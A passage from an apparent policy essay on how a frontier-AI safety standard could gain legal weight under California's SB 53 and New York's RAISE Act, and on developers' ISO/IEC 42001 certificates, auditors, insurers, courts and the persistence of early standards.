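American national standards are voluntary, but two state laws mention national standards, and an INCITS framework for frontier AI would be an obvious candidate to count as one.

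The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started to train, a model with over 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a frontier AI framework, the state's term for a frontier safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, the first of which is "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

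The law therefore requires a description, but it does not name a standard or require the developer to adopt one. It also lists industry best practices alongside formal standards, so a developer could rely mainly on guidance that it and its competitors wrote.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is almost the same on this point. It requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it handles incorporating standards. Under that wording, a regulator could more easily object to a one-sentence answer, but still could not object to the developer's choice of standard.

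A standard can gain legal force through what a large developer chooses to write in its own framework, because both laws require large developers to comply with their frameworks. Suppose INCITS publishes its standard with the sentence on retesting after retraining. The table shows three things a developer might put in its framework and my best reading of the legal effect of each under the statutes.

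| What the framework states | What the state could probably enforce |
|---|---|
| The developer has read the standard and prefers its own methods | Very little, if this is true |
| The developer takes the standard into account | Little, since almost any conduct is consistent with it |
| The developer follows the standard's clause on retesting | Retesting, for as long as the promise stays in the framework |

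A developer that made the third promise could withdraw it later, but it would have to publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change, so the public would at least find out. A developer that falsely claimed to follow the standard could also violate both laws' rules against misleading statements.

In New York, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest that the main duties cover, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of that revenue. Bad publicity might harm the company more than the fine. Private citizens cannot sue under the act.

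An earlier version of the New York law would have given standards more weight. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) describes the bill the legislature passed as requiring reasonable safety protocols and barring the release of models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. A court deciding what was reasonable would have had good reason to look at a published standard. But the governor negotiated amendments, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* dates to March 2026, and the amended act has no such ban on release.

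The act has something like the EU's presumption of conformity, but only for reporting safety incidents. The state can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting rules are at least as strict as the act's, and a developer that follows those rules counts as complying. An INCITS standard would not qualify unless a federal agency issued it as a regulation or guidance document.

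New York's regulator may matter more than the wording of the act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the state's Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules under the act and has been a leading cybersecurity regulator for almost a decade. The act lets the department consider further reporting requirements. If it asked developers to explain every departure from a particular standard, for instance, the INCITS project would become much more important. The firm also warns that both state laws could conflict with federal efforts to limit state regulation of AI.

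Standards could also change whom California's law covers. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a state department must recommend each year whether to update definitions such as "frontier model" to reflect technological developments, scientific literature and "widely accepted national and international standards". A committee's definition could therefore reach the legislature even if no developer adopted the rest of its standard.

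Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a federal law that would let agencies start a formal standard-setting process and require companies to meet the resulting standards. Under such a law, a seat on INCITS/AI might give safety researchers nearly as much influence as advocates of joining hope for.

### Certificates held by frontier developers

Several leading developers already follow one formal AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, voluntarily. CEPA, a policy research centre, lists Amazon's cloud business, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM as certified. Meta and xAI are not on the list, though they may still be certified.

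The certificates differ in scope, so the name of the company alone reveals little:

- Anthropic (2025) announced a certificate for its AI management system, issued by the audit firm Schellman.
- OpenAI's *Security & privacy* describes a management system that covers its consumer and business AI products and its models.
- Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* lists Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app.
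- Microsoft obtained a certificate for Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot, and auditors also check Microsoft 365 Copilot.
- Gauthier and Leist, in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*, report a certificate for the management of IBM's Granite models.

Google's list consists of products, so a customer who reads it learns that an auditor looked at how Google manages the Gemini app, but not whether the auditor examined the decision to train the next Gemini model. OpenAI's description also includes models.

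The companies also differ in what they say certification proves. Anthropic called its certificate independent validation of a comprehensive framework for identifying and reducing risks. Google Cloud is more modest, noting that the standard does not mandate specific AI controls. CEPA notes that a certificate cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse Claude.

It is hard to tell whether certification changed what any of these developers did. Anthropic said its certificate built on existing work, including its own frontier safety framework. This fits Cihon's claim that standards do more for the rest of an industry than for its leaders.

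The auditors may be easier to influence. ISO does not inspect companies, so private firms do the audits. A separate 2025 standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for those firms. The profession is young, and CEPA reports that the UK's accreditation service approved its first certifier for ISO/IEC 42001, BSI, only in January 2026. A safety researcher on SC 42 could propose that any team auditing a frontier developer include someone who has tested models for dangerous capabilities. Without such a person, the team may confirm that a test took place but be unable to judge its quality.

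### Customers, insurers, courts and trade

CEPA attributes the certificates' appeal to nervous corporate customers, who want evidence that an outsider has examined how a company manages AI. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees thought few buyers had the power to insist on a standard. The fact that six companies have been certified suggests that many buyers together can have some effect, at least when they ask for something fairly easy to provide.

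However, customers mostly want to protect themselves. A bank will ask whether a model leaks the bank's data or gives its clients false information, but it has much less reason to pay for tests of whether the model could help a stranger attack a hospital. Governments have more reason to want those tests, and a government that buys a lot of AI could write a frontier standard into its contracts.

Insurers might offer lower premiums to developers that follow a standard, much as the Ontario workplace programme gave its members a rebate. But insurers set prices from past claims, and they have almost none for catastrophes caused by frontier models. The largest losses might also exceed what any insurer would cover. Insurance is therefore more likely to encourage precautions against ordinary failures than against catastrophes.

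In American negligence cases, either side can often use an industry standard as evidence of what a careful company would have done, though compliance is not usually conclusive. New York's act creates no right for victims to sue, but it leaves their rights under other laws intact. A hospital damaged by an attack could therefore cite a retesting clause that the developer had ignored. A developer could also defend itself by citing a weak standard it had followed, so researchers have good reason to oppose weak clauses as well as propose strong ones.

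Trade rules are the least promising route. The INCITS framework would gain little from the WTO provisions that Cihon described unless SC 42 also adopted it. Even then, a trading partner might use a weak international standard to challenge another country's stricter rules.

### How long early choices last

Advocates of joining are right that early texts tend to stay in use. The EU's 2026 amendments, for example, call for new standards for companies that must follow both the AI Act and older product laws, such as those on machinery. These standards should build on the harmonised standards that the Commission has already cited. A definition in EN 18286 may therefore spread to standards written by people who took no part in JTC 21.

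Some of what spreads will be judgements about safety. The European Ombudsman observed that, besides technical choices, the drafters of the AI Act standards have to make broader discretionary choices about the appropriate level of protection. After other committees copy such a choice, few people may remember that it was a choice.

State legislators also copy each other's definitions. New York's amended act repeats California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, including the thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured and more than $1 billion in damage. It also uses the same limit of 10^26 operations to define a frontier model. If a developer finds a way to train an equally dangerous model below that limit, neither law will cover it. California's yearly review could fix this, and a good definition from INCITS might help.

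The history of password rules is less encouraging. Security policies had for years required people to change their passwords every few months when, in 2017, NIST advised organisations to require a change only if there was evidence that someone had stolen the password, since people who expect to change a password tend to choose a weaker one. Yet the payment card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, still required a new password at least every 90 days in a version that remained valid until March 2024. For almost seven years, an auditor could fault a company for following NIST's newer advice. The next version of the standard relaxed the rule but did not abolish it.

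PCI DSS also binds companies without a general law requiring it. Shops that accept cards have to follow it under their contracts with banks and card networks, which can fine them or refuse their payments. Frontier AI has no such gatekeeper. The closest may be the cloud companies that rent computing power to developers, but Google and Microsoft build models themselves and might not want to enforce a standard.

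The 90-day rule probably lasted in part because it was easy to audit, since an auditor only had to look at a date. A yearly test of a frontier model would be similarly easy to audit, and the requirement could remain for just as long after researchers had found something better. The Berlin researcher's sentence has some of this weakness, since an auditor can compare the dates of training and testing without reading the results. The researcher could reduce the danger by adding that a developer may use a different method if it can show that the method finds at least as many problems.
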